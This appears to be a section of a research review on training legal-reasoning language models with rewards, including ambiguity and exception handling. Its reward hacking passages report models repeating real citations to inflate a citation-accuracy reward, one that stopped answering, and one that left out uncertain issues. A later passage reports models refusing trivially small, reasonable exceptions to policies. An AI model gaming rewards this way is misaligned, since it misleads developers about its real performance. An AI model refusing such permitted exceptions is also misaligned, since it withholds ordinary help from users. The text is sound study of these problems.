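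Rewarding only the result may also do little to improve the reasoning. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *LexReward* that legal reinforcement learning relies almost entirely on rewards for a checkable final answer. When they trained a model this way on Chinese injury and damage cases, its score for the final judgment rose from 36.1 to 37.6, but its score for the statutes it relied on fell from 39.4 to 37.9. Training with a reward model based on rubric scores for the reasoning gave slightly better results, with 38.5 for the judgment and 39.6 for the statutes. These differences are small but in the expected direction, since a reward for the result alone ignores how the model reached it.

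### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task any better. Hu and colleagues deliberately produced a clear case by adding a reward for the share of a model's statute citations that were genuine, a plausible defence against invented law. The reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the model's score for applying the right statutes hardly moved, from 0.667 to 0.669. The model was repeating genuine citations, which raised the number of citations per answer from about 3 to more than 12. For example, if an answer cites two real provisions and two invented ones once each, half its citations are genuine. Citing each real provision ten times raises the share to 91% without removing either invented one.

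To fix this, Hu and colleagues dropped the extra reward once it stopped improving results on a separate set of questions, and went back to the best earlier version of the model. The citation count then stayed close to 4, and the score for applying statutes rose to 0.681. But they needed questions with trusted answers to know when to drop the reward. A developer without such answers for hard cases can't tell when a reward has stopped helping on those cases.

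Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, went further and rewarded a model only for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because it stopped giving answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. Among the questions it answered, accuracy rose from 56% to 66%, but it answered only about 35 after training, too few to support a firm conclusion.

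Sahoo and Shenk had asked for the answer at the end of a response and capped responses at 256 tokens. The model's responses grew until they reached the cap, which cut off the answer. The model may have learned not to commit to an answer, or it may have run out of tokens. In a separate check, Sahoo and Shenk extracted the case names from its responses, and every one had the form of a real case name, so checking form alone would not catch invented cases.

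A rubric about the substance of a case is harder to exploit. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn 24,406 Korean judgments into lists of the issues the court considered and its conclusion on each. An answer earns up to five points for predicting the court's final order, two for raising the court's issues and three for reaching its conclusions on them. After training with this reward, a small model was significantly better at predicting the court's final order and its conclusions on the issues.

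However, the model raised fewer of the issues after training. Raising an issue never loses points directly, but a mistake about it often leads to the wrong final order, and the final order is worth half the total. Lee and colleagues think the model therefore learned to leave out the issues it was unsure about. An interpreter with that habit might stop mentioning the law on emergency crews when someone asks about the ambulance, even though the driver's case may depend on it.

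Some developers have another model score the output. Part of the reward for *Unilaw-R1* (2025) comes from a small general-purpose model that assesses whether the reasoning is logical, legally valid and consistent with the expected outcome. *ReGal* (Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) used AI feedback to train a model to predict and explain Indian judgments, but that model did worse than models trained on worked examples.

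The model that does the scoring needs checking too. Lawyers told Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, that they grade an answer by splitting it into separate assertions, checking whether each is correct and relevant, and looking for important omissions. A language model that followed the same steps gave relevance scores that correlated with lawyers' scores at 0.37 on one set of contract questions and 0.35 on another, higher than the other automatic methods. A grader like this may help to decide which answers a lawyer should look at first. If its scores were used as a training reward, the model being trained would have many opportunities to earn high scores with answers that lawyers would not rate highly.

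### Settled and disputed questions

The gains in these studies are all measured against one stored answer per question, usually from an exam or a court. Lee and colleagues also excluded cases in which the final order was at the judge's discretion, such as the length of a prison term within a range. This made their scoring fairer but removed questions to which the law allows more than one answer. Some of the remaining cases were probably hard, but the scoring treats the court's answer as correct in every case. The gains are therefore good evidence that training brings a model's answers closer to those of examiners and courts, but not that it helps the model read hard cases better.

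Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a reward that would work differently for the two kinds of question. A language model would translate the law into a formal language, and a separate program would check the result and supply the reward. For a filing deadline or a tax calculation, the program could prove that the answer follows from the translated rules. For a question such as whether a penalty is proportionate, it could check only that the argument covers every required step and that each step follows from the ones before. They report no training results.

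Their formal language builds on Catala, a programming language for statutes, in which each general rule comes with a list of exceptions. If one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two or more apply, it reports a conflict, and if none does, it applies the general rule. Catala helped find an error in the software that calculates French family benefits. But the reward would depend on the translation, so if the translator left ambulances off the list of exceptions to the vehicle ban, training would teach the interpreter that the ban covers them.

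Heydari and Leowald also discuss a theory by the philosopher John Horty that would let a program recognise some open questions. On this theory, each precedent ranks the reasons that the court weighed. Suppose a court has held that mopeds are banned from the park because they are fast and dangerous, even though people ride them for fun. A later court must then ban a motorised scooter that is also fast and dangerous. But no earlier court has weighed an emergency as a reason, so the precedents would allow a court to decide either way about an ambulance. A program built on Horty's theory could reward an interpreter for answering that the law is open. Dworkin, who thought that nearly every case has a right answer, would consider that answer a mistake.

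### Teaching models to make exceptions

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested whether models depart from a policy when people would. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a simple policy and six versions of a case that broke the policy by different amounts. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake but not to pay more than $10, and the price ranges from $10.01 to $25 across the versions. The researchers gave 303 people in the United States one randomly chosen version of each scenario, and gave 13 language models all the versions.

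The people were flexible about small breaches. Of those who saw the flour at $10.01, 92% would have bought it. About 60% approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside a company's delivery area, but only 9% approved one 15 miles outside. The models nearly always refused, however small the breach. GPT-4o's explanation was that paying the extra cent could upset the friend. Telling the models to reason like a consequentialist or a virtue ethicist made little difference.

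Further training worked better. DiSorbo and colleagues trained two models on people's responses, using either just the yes or no or the full explanation. They then measured how far each model's refusal rate was from people's, in percentage points:

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no labels | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

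Explanations worked much better than labels for GPT-4o, even though it had only 50 explanations per scenario and 303 labels. For Gemini, labels worked slightly better. DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people decide and not only what they decide, but only the GPT-4o results clearly support this. Even that comparison is a little uneven, because the tests of explanations and labels didn't cover exactly the same scenarios. The result in the last row is more impressive, because models trained on one scenario moved closer to people on scenarios they had not trained on. A further check suggested they had not simply learned to refuse less often.

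The target in this experiment was agreement with laypeople, which may be reasonable for buying flour or accepting the return of a shirt that arrived torn, but is less suitable for law. In one scenario, a family earns one dollar more than the income limit for welfare benefits, and 79% of participants who saw it would have paid the benefits. If a statute sets the limit and gives officials no discretion, the payment is unlawful, and training on these responses would teach an interpreter to make an invalid exception. DiSorbo and colleagues point out that specialists may follow policies more closely than laypeople and that the same method could use their judgments instead. A model trained on benefits officers' decisions would probably refuse the family more often, but it would still be learning to agree with the officers.

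A model can also match people's refusal rates without treating similar cases alike. If 60% of people approve a delivery, a model that approves it at random 60% of the time matches their rate, but it could give different answers to two customers at the same address.

### Ambiguity collapse

If a model is trained to give one answer, it may do so even where the law supports several. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a word has several legitimate interpretations but a model settles on one, bypassing the ways people would normally argue about it. The term covers ambiguous words, such as "harmful", which can refer to physical or emotional harm, and vague words, such as "tall", which has no exact boundary. It does not cover words whose meaning is clear from the context.

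In 2023, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts". It used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of reviewing every book by hand. A committee of librarians would also have had to decide what the phrase meant, but its members could have disagreed openly, and parents could have asked them to explain their decision.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions settle ambiguous words all the time, but they think models differ in three ways: many people ask the same few systems, users tend to treat a fluent answer as final, and users usually have no procedure for challenging it. They also warn that one model's reading can become entrenched when others reuse its output. If a model's label for the electric scooter goes into a benchmark as the correct answer, developers may train later models to match it. They make a conceptual argument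 and don't estimate how often ambiguity collapse happens or how much harm it does.

Settling on one reading is sometimes appropriate. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) stresses that a judge has a duty to decide even when the law is unclear. An AI judge would have to either uphold or cancel the ambulance driver's fine. A lawyer advising the driver beforehand has no such duty, and would serve the client badly by presenting a doubtful reading as certain.

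### One answer or several

Developers could instead train an interpreter to report the defensible readings of a text and how much support each has. This would require a different scoring rule, because rewarding a model for agreeing with individual lawyers pushes it to give the majority's answer every time. Suppose 60 of 100 lawyers think the vehicle ban covers electric scooters, and a model earns a point for matching the answer of a randomly chosen lawyer. It will match 60% of the time if it always answers that the ban applies, but only 52% of the time if it gives each answer as often as the lawyers do.

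Now suppose the model reports a probability that the lawyer will say the ban applies, and the developers use the Brier score. A forecast of 1 has an average loss of 0.40, while a forecast of 0.6 has a loss of 0.24, the lowest possible. With this rule, training pushes the model toward reporting the real split.

| | Training toward one answer | Training toward a spread |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery van | Check that the model excludes it | Check that nearly all the weight is on excluding it |
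| Electric scooter | Compare the answer with a chosen court or panel | Compare the weights with the answers of many lawyers, and check the sources cited for each reading |
| Ambulance, after the council adds "except emergency vehicles" | Check that the model allows it | Check that the spread shrinks to one reading |
| Likely bad habit | Confidence in every case | Doubt in every case |

Easy cases like the delivery van could help keep a model from learning to doubt everything. Sahoo and Shenk's model shows what can happen when a reward has no penalty for failing to answer. Developers would need to include many easy cases and penalise a model for treating them as open to dispute. They would also need to exclude frivolous readings, perhaps by asking lawyers who reject a reading whether a competent colleague could still defend it.

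The lawyers' answers, like a survey of the public, can properly test only a forecast of what such people will say. If the lawyers split 60 to 40, the law might leave the question open, or it might have a right answer that 40 or 60 percent of them missed. The Brier score would be the same in either case. A panel with more textualists would also split differently, and training on its answers would produce a different model.

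The result would depend less on the panel if the interpreter reported a separate answer for each method, such as "the ban applies on a textualist reading but not on a purposivist one". Textualists and purposivists could then each check the answer for their own method. Each group would probably agree more often than a mixed panel would, though textualists also disagree among themselves about what their method requires.

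An AI judge could report the same readings and then decide by a tie-breaking rule that the legislature or a higher court had set in advance, such as resolving serious doubt about a penalty in the defendant's favour. Anyone who knew how much doubt it had reported could check whether it had followed the rule. They would have to consult the lawyers again to check whether that much doubt was justified.
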